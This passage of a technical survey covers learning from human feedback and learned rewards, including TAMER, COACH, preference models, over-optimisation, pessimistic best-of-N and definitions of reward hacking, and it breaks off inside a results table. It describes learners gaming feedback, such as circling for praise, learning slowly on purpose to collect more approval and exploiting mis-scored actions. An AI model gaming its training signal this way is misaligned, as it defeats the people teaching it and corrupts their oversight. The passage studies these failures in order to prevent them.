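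Querying the teacher fixes most of this. When the robot is at the locked door, the teacher tells it to try the other one. If switching doors takes 4 steps, the expected number of extra steps falls to 0.5 × 4 = 2. This works because the failed push reveals the hidden fact, the policy can take that failure into account, and the mistake is easy to undo. If the wrong door opened onto a steep staircase, the robot could fall before the teacher's advice could help.

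Even after such training, the robot may miss the best policy available to it. Suppose a sign in the room shows which door is open, and reading it takes one step. Reading the sign first would always add just that one step, which is less than 2, but the teacher never recommends it because the teacher already knows which door is open. DAgger therefore never learns to read the sign.

Minimising the teacher's cost-to-go doesn't solve the problem either. Guessing a door has an average cost-to-go of 2. Reading the sign has a cost-to-go of 1, but so does standing still for a step, because in either case the teacher would then take over and walk to the open door. A learner that stands still faces the same choice at the next step, so it could wait forever. To value information correctly, the learner has to count the costs of its own later ignorance, for example by using its own cost-to-go instead of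 the teacher's.

The self-distillation teachers in the previous section had a similar advantage. A teacher that already has the answer doesn't need to check its work, so it may not favour a token that starts a useful check.

### Hidden causes in recorded data

Hidden information can also mislead a learner about cause and effect. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) gives the example of an airline whose prices and sales both rise during holidays. If the sales records don't include dates, a learner may conclude that higher prices increase sales, and so raise prices in an ordinary week.

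The season is a hidden confounder, an unrecorded variable that affects both the action and its outcome. One remedy is an instrumental variable, which affects the outcome only through its effect on the action. Fuel prices can be used as an instrument here. When fuel becomes more expensive, ticket prices rise for a reason unrelated to demand, so the resulting change in sales reflects the effect of price.

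Shao extends this approach to imitation from fixed recordings where the expert sees some of the hidden variables. The learner's policy uses the history of the run, because earlier events can reveal some of what the expert knew. It must also not mistake correlations caused by hidden noise for reasons behind the expert's actions. Shao writes the problem as a set of equations in which prediction errors must average zero under certain conditions, and derives an algorithm with a guaranteed rate of convergence. The algorithm outperformed earlier methods in tests that included simulated ticket pricing and robot control. The guarantee relies on assumptions about the hidden variables that may be impossible to confirm from the recordings alone.

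### What the teacher's actions cannot reveal

In the room with two doors, the teacher's answers look like coin tosses to the robot. A very noisy teacher or two teachers with different preferences could produce the same answers, so the answers alone don't show which explanation is correct. The robot should look for the sign if the teacher has hidden information, but it can choose either door if the teachers just have different preferences.

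Sriraman and colleagues give a similar example with a single state. Suppose the teacher answers "right" 90% of the time and "left" 10% of the time. The teacher may always intend "right" but sometimes slip, or may never slip and sometimes choose "left" deliberately. Even unlimited data cannot distinguish these possibilities. NAILGUN avoids the ambiguity by assuming that the clean teacher is deterministic, so the "left" answers must be noise.

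Errors that always point the same way are harder to deal with. If a teacher believes the best speed is 12 when it is 10, CLIC's sets will shrink around 12. The loss can reach zero and the teacher will stop making corrections, but the robot will still drive too fast.

No other loss computed from the same feedback can solve this problem. Suppose the teacher always goes left. In one world, left costs 0 and right costs 1. In another, the costs are reversed and the teacher is always wrong. The feedback is identical in both, so a given training method produces the same policy. If that policy goes left with probability p, its cost is 1 − p in the first world and p in the second. Its regret against the best policy is therefore at least 0.5 in one of them.

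More queries, a larger policy class or an accumulated loss would not change this result. The learner needs other evidence, such as observed costs or a different kind of feedback. Ratings, for example, might reveal the mistake, though they can also be biased.

A learner can also overcome the teacher's errors if it knows how they arise. Suppose noise replaces 70% of a deterministic teacher's answers with "left". If the teacher intends to go right, 70% of its answers will be "left". A learner that knows about the noise can work out the teacher's intention from a single answer of "right", while one that doesn't would follow the majority and go left.

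## Is a person's approval an immediate judgement or a reward to be added up?

A learner can misread feedback even when the teacher makes no mistakes. Suppose a person teaching a robot to walk to a door says "good" after one of its steps. The person may mean that the step was right, that it deserves a reward, or that it was better than what the robot usually does. Software can record all three as +1, but each requires a different training objective. Most research on this question uses rewards instead of costs, so higher numbers are better.

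### Three readings, three algorithms

TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, treats approval as a judgement of the action just taken. Knox and Stone (2014) describe how it works in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. People take a fraction of a second to react, so TAMER spreads each signal over the last few actions. It then fits a model R̂(s,a) that predicts how much approval action a would receive in state s, and picks the action with the highest prediction. It ignores later approval because, on this reading, the person has already taken the action's consequences into account.

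The second reading treats approval as a reward. A reinforcement learning algorithm then maximises the predicted approval over the whole run,

R̂(s_0,a_0) + γR̂(s_1,a_1) + γ²R̂(s_2,a_2) + …,

where the discount γ sets how much later approval counts. With γ = 0, this is the same as TAMER's objective.

COACH, a method by MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, treats approval as an advantage:

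A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s).

Here Q^π(s,a) is the total reward the person expects if the learner takes action a and then follows its current policy π. V^π(s) is the average of Q^π(s,a) over the actions π might take. After feedback f, COACH changes the policy's parameters by

step size × f × ∇log π(a|s).

If f equals the advantage on average, these updates follow the gradient of the person's true objective and converge to a local optimum. The learner doesn't need to observe the reward, because the person has already accounted for the later effects of each action.

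On this reading, a person can praise an action at first and criticise the same action later. Suppose three actions lead to total rewards of 1, 2 and 3. The middle action has an advantage of +1 while the learner nearly always takes the worst action, and −1 once the learner has switched to the best.

*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) uses the fact that the advantages of a policy's own later actions average zero, whatever it has just done. So if a person's feedback gives exact advantages, including later feedback adds noise to the update but doesn't change its average direction.

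### How praise can make circling worth more than finishing

If people mostly praise, however, the sum can mislead the learner. Suppose the robot is next to the door, and going through it earns +10 and ends the episode. The robot can instead walk round a table and return to the same spot in four steps. The person says "good" for the first three steps and "bad" for the fourth, so each lap earns +1, +1, +1 and −1.

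With discount γ, circling forever is worth

(1 + γ + γ² − γ³) / (1 − γ⁴).

| Discount γ | Value of circling forever | Value of going through the door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 5.8 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 10.8 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 50.8 | 10 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 10 |

At γ = 0.99, the person would have to give a reward of more than 50.8 for going through the door. At γ = 1, no finite reward would be enough. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem.

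People's feedback often has the positive bias that causes it. Knox and Stone looked at 46 people who had trained learners to play Tetris or drive a simulated car up a hill. Of these, 45 gave more positive than negative feedback, and the other gave equal amounts. Even people whose Tetris players performed very badly gave mostly praise. This is also evidence against reading feedback as an exact advantage, because feedback for the learner's current behaviour should then average zero.

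*Artificial learners adopting normative conventions from human teachers* (Cederborg, 2017) describes an experiment in which a learner moved to a bad location and then took several good actions that brought it back to where it had started. Teachers tended to give more praise for the recovery than punishment for the mistake. A learner that adds up approval could therefore increase its total by making mistakes and correcting them. The experimenters also compared models of how people use feedback, but none fully explained the teachers' behaviour.

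MacGlashan and colleagues cite *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, a 2015 study by Ho, Littman and others, for similar reward cycles and for the observation that people give less feedback as the learner improves. Cederborg points out that a learner could exploit this habit too. If the teacher mostly praises but stops once the lesson is over, the learner earns more approval by learning slowly on purpose.

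### Discounting in episodic and continuing tasks

Knox and Stone tested how far ahead a learner should look. They first trained new learners to maximise the approval predicted by models of 19 people who had trained TAMER learners to drive the car up the hill. With a discount factor of γ = 1, all 19 new learners ended with the worst possible score, and with γ = 0.99, 18 did. They collected more predicted approval than learners with low γ, but they didn't reach the top.

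The 19 people had trained a learner that maximised immediate approval, and they might have given different feedback to one that looked further ahead. So in a second experiment, people trained a simulated robot that already used the discount being tested. The robot had to navigate a grid of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 steps. After exclusions, each of the five discounts had between 7 and 10 trainers.

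Success again fell as γ rose. Significantly fewer robots reached the goal the maximum of five times with γ = 0.9 or γ = 1 than with γ = 0. For 86.6% of the trainers, the feedback around at least one loop added up to a positive total. Some people adapted to the robot, and at the highest values of γ most gave more punishment than praise. The robots that succeeded at those values were the ones whose trainers gave the most negative feedback.

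Knox and Stone then made the task continuing, so that the robot returned to the start after reaching the goal and kept collecting approval. This removes much of the incentive to avoid finishing. In the door example, suppose the route from the start takes ten steps, with +1 for each of the first nine and +10 for the last. Repeating the route earns 1.9 per step, while circling the table earns 0.5.

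In this version, performance was generally high and did not depend on the discount, as long as it was below 1. Robots with high discounts, which look further ahead, also seemed to learn where the goal was rather than only the steps that had earned praise, so they coped better when the environment changed. A learner that considers only immediate approval needs a person to teach it the new route.

These results depended on fast and thorough planning. The software updated its estimate for every cell about 40 times per step. When it favoured cells near the robot's current position, as many practical algorithms do, performance fell even in the continuing task. For learners that can't plan this thoroughly, changing the task may not make it safe to add up approval.

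### Feedback on progress

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether approval depends on the learner's earlier behaviour by asking people to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. The researchers fixed its behaviour in advance. In the first two runs, different groups saw it perform badly, acceptably or well. In the third run, every group saw it take the same acceptable but indirect route.

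On a scale from −50 to 50, people who had seen the bad dog gave the first step of that route an average of 9.8, those who had seen the acceptable one gave it −18.3, and those who had seen the good one gave it −10.8. TAMER predicts approval from the state and action, which were the same for all three groups, so it cannot represent this difference.

The experiment shows that feedback depends on past behaviour, but it doesn't confirm COACH's formula. Repeating the acceptable route should have had an advantage of about zero, yet it received clearly negative feedback. The formula also predicts the harshest feedback after good behaviour, but the difference between the acceptable and good groups was not significant.

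MacGlashan and colleagues also compared COACH and TAMER on a small wheeled robot that chose an action about 30 times a second. The robot learned all five behaviours with COACH, each in less than two minutes. With TAMER, it learned the three simplest but failed at the other two, which combined earlier lessons.

One reason is that a small reward can undo learning in TAMER. Suppose many quick rewards have trained TAMER to predict 10 for staying still and 5 for moving forward. If the robot then stays still and receives a single +1, TAMER lowers its prediction of 10. The prediction may fall below 5, in which case the robot starts to move. With COACH, any positive feedback makes the action more likely. However, the trainer was one of the researchers and used teaching strategies that COACH was designed for, so the comparison may overstate COACH's advantage with other teachers.

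### When silence is feedback

Instead of giving scores, a person supervising a robot may take control only when something goes wrong. CLIC, described in the previous section, learns only from such interventions. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) also learns from the periods when the person does not intervene. The method assumes that the person considers a set of state-action pairs good enough, takes over as soon as the robot leaves that set, and then steers it back.

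Expert Intervention Learning (EIL) learns a score Q(s,a) and picks the action with the lowest score. The score must satisfy three conditions, each with its own loss. B is a fixed threshold.

| What happened | Condition on the score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The robot acted and the person did not intervene | Q(s,a) ≤ B | max(0, Q(s,a) − B) |
| The robot acted just before the person took over | Q(s,a) > B | max(0, B − Q(s,a)) |
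| The person chose action a after taking over | Q(s,a) < Q(s,a′) for every other action a′ | Sum over a′ of max(0, Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′)) |

For example, with B = 0, a score of 0.4 for an action that the person allowed adds 0.4 to the loss, while any score below zero adds nothing. The third condition alone would teach the robot how to recover, and the first two also teach it to avoid situations it would need to recover from. In driving tests, the robot learned to avoid collisions from about one minute of human control.

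EIL has the same kind of guarantee as DAgger for its loss on the learner's own states. But a low loss does not always mean the robot has learned what the person wants. If Q equals B for every action in every state, all three losses in the table are zero, even though the score favours no action. Requiring a margin between good and bad scores, as the hinge loss does, would exclude this solution.

The losses also treat every allowed action as acceptable, so they don't distinguish the best driving from driving the person merely tolerates. How close the result is to optimal depends on when the person intervenes. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, described earlier, a policy that never makes the teacher step in has regret of at most pT against the teacher, where p is the rise in cost-to-go that the teacher tolerates at each step. The learner does not need to see the true cost, but the bound is guaranteed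 only if the person follows the rule reliably, and someone who is distracted may stay silent when the rule calls for stepping in.

Another option is to treat each intervention as a penalty and minimise the total through reinforcement learning, as Luo and others did in a 2023 method called RLIF. The learner then avoids actions that lead to an intervention several steps later, even if the person didn't object to them at the time. It could also learn to stand still if the person never intervenes when nothing happens.

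### Two ways to read a comparison

The same question arises when a person compares two segments (short stretches of a run) and chooses the better one. The choice may reflect what happened during the segments or how good the decisions were. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) compare these two possibilities in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*.

The usual model assumes that people compare partial returns. A segment's partial return is the sum of the rewards within it, so anything that happens afterwards does not count. If G_1 and G_2 are the partial returns of two segments, the probability of choosing the first is

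1 / (1 + e^(−(G_1 − G_2))).

The alternative model replaces each G with the segment's negative regret. Here regret measures how far the actions in a segment fall short of optimal ones:

regret = the sum over its steps of V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t,a_t).

V*(s) is the highest total reward the learner can expect from state s, and Q*(s,a) is the highest it can expect after taking action a there. In both models, the loss for each comparison is the negative log of the probability of the person's choice.

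Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches its goal. In one segment it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model gives each a probability of 0.5, and its loss is 0.69 whichever the person chooses. The regret is 0 for the segment that approaches the goal and 4 for the other. If the person chooses the segment that approaches the goal, the regret model's loss is only 0.02.

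The two models also differ when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a gamble wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability, while refusing it earns nothing. Accepting is worth 0.5 on average, so the regret model favours accepting even when a segment shows the gamble losing. The partial-return model favours refusing over any gamble that lost.

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons between all possible segments are enough to recover the set of optimal policies if people choose by regret. Optimal segments have zero regret and all others have more, so the optimal actions are those that appear in the top-ranked segments.

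This does not always work if people choose by partial return. Adding 2 to every reward changes a reward of -1 per step into a reward of 1. Comparisons between segments of equal length stay the same, because both totals rise by the same amount. But the learner now gets more reward by never reaching the goal, as in the circling example. More comparisons of this kind would not reveal the mistake.

Knox and colleagues taught 50 people a delivery game and collected 1,812 choices between short routes to see which model describes people better. The average loss was 0.57 under the regret model and 0.62 under the partial-return model, compared with 0.69 for guessing. With the difference in partial returns held constant, people still tended to prefer the route whose final position was better relative to its start.

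The regret model also led to near-optimal policies more often when the software learned from only about 18 to 90 choices. With about 180 or more, both models always did. The researchers had chosen some of the comparisons to help the partial-return model, which had performed worse than random behaviour without them. However, the participants knew the rewards, and the game had no chance events. People may not recognise good decisions as easily in a less familiar task.

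### When the learned reward is really an advantage

Most software assumes that people choose between segments by partial return. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) ask what this software learns if people actually choose by regret. A segment's regret is the negative sum of its optimal advantages, A*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s). In that case, software that fits a function g by comparing its sum over each segment will learn an approximation of A*, even if engineers call g a reward, because the name doesn't change the loss.

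If the approximation of the advantage is exact, using it as a reward does no harm. The best action in every state has an advantage of zero and every other action has a negative one, so the highest possible total is zero. Maximising the immediate advantage therefore leads to the same policies as maximising the sum, at any discount.

Small errors can break this agreement. Suppose the software gives each step round the table an advantage of +0.05, when the true advantage is zero or less. Choosing the action with the highest value in each state may still give the right behaviour, but if the learner adds the values up with γ = 1, its total grows without limit as it circles. If every loop has a negative total instead, the learner will try to end the episode, even in a task that it should continue.

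Knox and colleagues compared the two ways of using g in 1,080 training runs on small grid worlds, with simulated preferences. Performance differed in only 75 runs. They had correctly predicted the better method in 73 of these, based on the sign of the most rewarding loop's total and whether the best policy ended the task.

Extending segments past the end of an episode with zero-reward steps partly fixes this. A segment that ends early then contains fewer ordinary steps than one that doesn't, so adding a constant to the reward of every ordinary step changes the comparison between them. In tests on 30 grid worlds, extending segments moved the highest learned value in each state closer to zero but did not remove the error entirely.

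Interpreting approval as an advantage also fits a common way of training language models. People compare single responses, and training maximises the score of each response without counting later turns of the conversation. Knox and colleagues argue that this is hard to justify if the score is a reward, because rewards from later turns should also count. If the score is an advantage, it already reflects those later effects.

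### Can the question change the answer?

Other models of preference fall between the two. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a segment's appeal is its partial return plus the value a person expects from its final state. Suppose someone prefers a segment in which a robot picks up a key, because the key will open a door. A reward function learned under the partial-return model may reward picking up the key itself, and the robot may then pick it up and drop it repeatedly. *SP3O* (2026) also assumes that people imagine what would happen after a segment, but without relying on all the regret model's assumptions.

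In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to make people follow a chosen preference model, rather than looking for the model that best describes them. They used games similar to the delivery game. When the screen showed each segment's partial return or regret, people's choices moved significantly towards the model based on that number. Showing these numbers would not work in practice, because calculating them requires the true reward.

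Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also taught groups of ten people to calculate one of the two quantities. Again, both groups' choices matched the intended model better than those of an untrained group. Training people in partial return therefore lowered that model's loss, but the rewards learned from their choices led to good policies less often than those learned from untrained people. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of identifying the reward with the partial-return model.

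In a new game, training in partial return still influenced people's choices, but training in regret did not. The group trained in regret reported more difficulty concentrating. Even so, the regret model fitted the choices of people trained in neither model better than the partial return model fitted the choices of people trained in partial return.

Changing the question had a smaller effect. With nine people per group, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices significantly towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved them slightly towards regret, but the change was not significant. In both cases, learning with the matching model produced near-optimal policies more often than when people were asked the neutral question, "Which path do you prefer?"

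Another version of the game had tunnels that led to random places. The researchers asked ten people which path they would prefer to start with, hoping they would consider where each path had ended, including any luck. Their choices instead moved significantly towards the regret model, which ignores luck. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting separate answers to different questions. For example, a person asked about outcomes could say that winning a lottery is better than losing, and when asked about decisions could still say that buying a ticket was a mistake.

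## When does a learned reward lead to a policy that is good under the true one?

Whether engineers interpret people's judgements as rewards or as advantages, they get a function that scores actions, and training searches for a policy with a high total score. This search also finds actions whose scores are mistakenly high. Guaranteeing good performance under the true reward therefore requires limiting either the errors or how much the policy can exploit them.

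### Small errors everywhere

Suppose the learned reward r̂(s,a) differs from the true reward r(s,a) by at most ε for every state s and action a. Let V(π) be the expected total true reward of a policy π over T steps, and V̂(π) the same total under r̂. Each step adds an error of at most ε, so V̂(π) and V(π) differ by at most Tε for every policy.

Let π_best be the best policy under the true reward and π̂ the best under the learned one. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets* (2022) splits this kind of regret into three parts:

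V(π_best) − V(π̂) = [V(π_best) − V̂(π_best)] + [V̂(π_best) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)].

The first and third parts are at most Tε each. The second cannot be positive, because no policy has a higher learned reward than π̂. The regret is therefore at most 2Tε.

With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 2. The actual loss can be this large. Suppose the best route earns 0.50 per step and another earns 0.48, but the learned reward is 0.49 per step for both. Training may then settle on the worse route and lose 0.02 at each of the 100 steps, a total of 2.

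Unlike most bounds for imitation, this one compares the learner with the best possible policy. But it requires the learned reward to be accurate even for states and actions that nobody has judged, and engineers can measure the reward's error only on the judgements they have.

### One wrong score in a thousand

A small average error is much easier to achieve, but it guarantees far less. Suppose the learner makes a single choice among 1,000 actions, of which 99 have a true reward of 0.9 and the other 901 have a true reward of 0. The learned reward is exactly right except for one of those 901 actions, which it scores at 1.

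The learned reward has an average error of 0.001 over all the actions and correctly ranks 99.9% of the pairs that differ in true reward. Yet the policy that maximises it always picks the worthless action and has a regret of 0.9. More judgements may not reveal the mistake, because if people judge 500 actions drawn at random, there is a 61% chance that the worthless action never comes up.

Weaker optimisation would do better here. In best-of-N sampling, a reference policy proposes N candidates, and the software returns the one with the highest learned reward. The table gives the average result when the reference policy picks among the 1,000 actions at random.

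| Candidates, N | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| 5,000 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Choosing the action with the highest learned reward works well with up to about 50 candidates. With 1,000, the worthless action is among the candidates 63% of the time, and it is chosen whenever it appears. This pattern, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward peaks and then falls, is called over-optimisation.

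### Coverage

An average error is more informative if the final policy stays close to the data. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) measure this closeness in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* with a coverage coefficient C. C is the ratio of the policy's probability for an action to the reference policy's probability for it, averaged over actions drawn from the policy. In the example, C is 1 for the reference policy, 10 for a policy that picks at random among the 100 highest-scoring actions, and 1,000 for a policy that always picks the same action.

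If ε² is now the mean squared error over the reference policy's choices, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

average error over the policy's own choices ≤ √(Cε²).

In the example, ε² is 0.001. The limit is 1 for the policy that always picks the worthless action, and this is also its actual error. The limit is 0.1 for the random choice among the top 100.

Coverage of whole runs can deteriorate quickly as the number of steps grows. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives an example with one state and two actions, where the data come from a policy that chooses between the actions at random. A policy that always takes the first action is twice as likely to take it at each step as the random policy, so over 20 steps its run is about a million times as likely. A method that reweights whole runs needs a correspondingly large amount of data, but one that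 compares individual state-action pairs does not, because the ratio at each step is still 2.

The strongest condition is all-policy coverage, which requires C to be bounded for every policy the search could choose. The three-part argument then gives a regret of at most 2√(Cε²), so ordinary maximisation is safe. Few datasets satisfy this condition, because they would have to cover even absurd policies that no one would want data on. Single-policy coverage requires only that the data cover one good policy. The example meets this weaker condition, because choosing at random among the 99 good actions has a C of about 10, but ordinary maximisation still fails there.

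### Pessimism about uncertain rewards

Single-policy coverage is enough if the learner is pessimistic, meaning that it ranks policies by a value they almost certainly reach rather than by a best guess. Suppose V̂(π) is never higher than V(π). The third part of the regret is then zero or negative, and so is the second, which leaves

V(π_best) − V(π̂) ≤ V(π_best) − V̂(π_best).

A policy's pessimistic value is its estimated score minus the possible error. When policies are ranked this way, only the estimate for the best policy still matters, because uncertainty about a bad policy can no longer make it win. For example, if a worthless action is scored at 1 but could be wrong by 1, its pessimistic value is 0. An action scored at 0.9 with a possible error of 0.05 has a pessimistic value of 0.85, so it is chosen instead.

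Huang and colleagues apply this idea to a language model that answers a prompt. Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, has three steps:

1. The reference model writes N responses, and the reward model scores them.
2. The software finds the threshold λ at which the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) over these responses is 1. The number β sets how cautious the method is.
3. It then goes through sampled responses and accepts each one with a probability proportional to max(0, (score − λ)/β), stopping at the first it accepts.

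In effect, this maximises the learned reward minus β times a χ² (chi-squared) penalty. The penalty equals (C − 1)/2, so it grows as the policy moves away from the reference model.

**Theorem.** Fix a prompt. Let the true and learned rewards lie between 0 and R, where R is at least 1, and let ε² be the mean squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's responses, with 0 < ε² ≤ 1. For any β > 0, let N be at least a constant times (R/β) log(R/(βε)). Then, for any comparison policy π_c with coverage coefficient C,

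V(π_c) − V(π̂) ≤ constant × (√(Cε²) + βC + ε²/β).

If β = ε/√C, all three terms equal √(Cε²), so the regret is of that order. Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee regret below ¼√(Cε²) when C is at least 16.

In the example with 1,000 actions, this formula sets β at about 0.01. With enough samples, the method picks the worthless action 2% of the time and a good one 98% of the time, for an average true reward of 0.88. It succeeds because an action's probability rises only in proportion to how far its score exceeds λ, so the one action with a score of 1 gets much less probability than the 99 actions with scores of 0.9 get together.

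The usual penalty for language models, the KL divergence from the reference model, instead multiplies each response's probability by e^(score/β). With β = 0.01, it would put more than 99% of the probability on the worthless action. With β = 0.1, the true reward would return to about 0.88, so the KL penalty can work here too if engineers choose β well. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, in other problems, no choice of β gives the KL penalty the guarantee above.

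Best-of-N's only setting, N, controls both how widely it searches and how exposed it is to errors in the learned reward. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its regret is at most RC/N + √(Nε²), so increasing N reduces the first term and increases the second. Even with the best N, the regret can be of order ε^(2/3) instead of ε, or about 0.046 instead of 0.01 when ε is 0.01. It is of order ε if the comparison policy never makes any response much more likely than the reference model does.

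In experiments with the small model Phi-3-Mini and 8,192 responses per problem, the benefit of pessimism depended on the reward model. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N lowered accuracy on school-level maths problems by 5.6% relative to a single response, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method raised it by 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were within the margin of error, and the pessimistic results used the best β for each case.

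Any such penalty has to refer to the policy that the data came from. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compares a KL penalty with a bonus for randomness and explains that the penalty grows as the policy drifts and pulls it back, whereas the bonus has no such effect. Training with the bonus was very sensitive to the learning rate.

### How much optimisation the data can support

More human judgements should allow the policy to move further from the reference. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) calculate how much further. They start from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), who measured optimisation by K, the KL divergence from the reference policy, and found that true reward at first rose roughly with √K, then levelled off or fell.

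Aouad and colleagues model the true rewards of responses as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. People have made M comparisons, and a share p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. The expected gain over the reference policy is then at most

σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The second part of the minimum comes from counting the relevant responses in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, about 2pM of which are relevant, and picking the best of n draws from a bell curve gains about σ√(2 log n). For example, with 50,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the data cover at most about 1,000 relevant responses. The logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9, so increasing K beyond 6.9 does not raise the limit. Benefiting from each further unit of K requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons.

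To test the formula, they trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak true reward, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%.

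A curve based on log M fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than that for a square root. The researchers found each peak by measuring the true reward at many values of N. Engineers can't do that when the true objective is hidden, so they need another rule for when to stop.

### Changes that leave the best policy the same

Large errors in a learned reward can be disastrous, but some large differences between two reward functions don't matter. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes which policy is best. However, adding a constant to the reward at every step can change the best policy if the learner controls when the episode ends.

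A less obvious case is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. Engineers choose a potential Φ(s) for each state, such as a measure of closeness to the goal, and replace the reward for moving from s to s′ by

r(s,a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the short proof that this is safe. Over a run, each potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the discounts match, so all the intermediate terms cancel. What remains is γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0). The starting state doesn't depend on the policy, and the other term vanishes in an endless task with γ below 1 and bounded potentials. In a task that ends, engineers can remove it by setting the potential of every final state to zero.

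Suppose a robot walks back and forth between a spot with potential 0 and one with potential 10, with γ = 0.9. The step forward earns a bonus of 9, and the step back earns a penalty of 10. Discounted by one step, that penalty is 9, so the round trip earns no net bonus. The praise in the earlier circling example did not cancel like this. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against the common statement that loops produce no shaping reward, since single steps can earn a positive bonus and only the discounted sum cancels.

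Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from scaling, shaping of this form is the only reward change based on single transitions that preserves the best policies in every environment. The exact optimal advantage can safely serve as a reward because it is, on average, the true reward shaped with Φ(s) = V*(s), the highest total reward the learner can expect from s.

A low error in the 2Tε bound is sufficient for a policy that is good under the true reward, but it is not necessary, because two reward functions can differ by thousands in every state and still have the same best policy.

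### Two definitions of a safe proxy

Preserving the best policy may not be enough, because training rarely finds it. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) look for a proxy, meaning a learned or hand-written reward, that is safe at every stage of training. They call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward.

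In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it favours cleaning the attic alone over cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth 2. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally is unhackable, as long as the robot doesn't choose at random whether to clean a room.

This changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and never cleans any other room. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom with probability 0.5. Their expected proxy rewards are 0.6 and 0.5, but their expected true rewards are 0.6 and 1.5, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

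Skalse and colleagues prove that if the learner can choose any policy, including random ones, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, apart from trivial cases in which one of the rewards treats all policies alike. A policy's total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so it is linear in these frequencies. If two rewards increase in even slightly different directions, some small change in the frequencies raises one and lowers the other. Restricting the learner to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because such small changes are still possible. If the learner instead chooses from a finite list of policies, there is always some unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward.

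The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A proxy for dishwashing counts as hackable if some policy washes dishes badly but solves climate change, even though training would never find that policy. A hackable proxy may therefore cause no trouble in practice.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, set a more practical standard based on a reference policy. A proxy counts as reasonable if its correlation ρ with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and describes it as less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition.

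A high correlation alone does not prevent hacking. In the example with 1,000 actions it is 0.993, but the proxy's best policy earns 0, compared with 0.089 for the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore add a term for distance. Let G be the gain in average true reward over the reference policy and Ĝ the gain in proxy reward, each in units of that reward's standard deviation under the reference policy. For any policy that stays within the states and actions that the reference policy sometimes visits,

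G ≥ (1/ρ) × (Ĝ − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)).

Here χ² is C − 1, with C calculated from how often each policy visits each state and takes each action. For a random choice among the 100 highest-scoring actions, χ² is 9 and Ĝ is 3.0, so the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 2.67 standard deviations. The actual gain is 2.98. For the policy that always picks the worthless action, χ² is 999, and the bound and the actual gain are both −0.33.

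The bound suggests subtracting a penalty proportional to √χ² during training. In five tasks, Laidlaw and colleagues compared this penalty with the usual KL penalty on actions. The table shows median true reward, where higher is better.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
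| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
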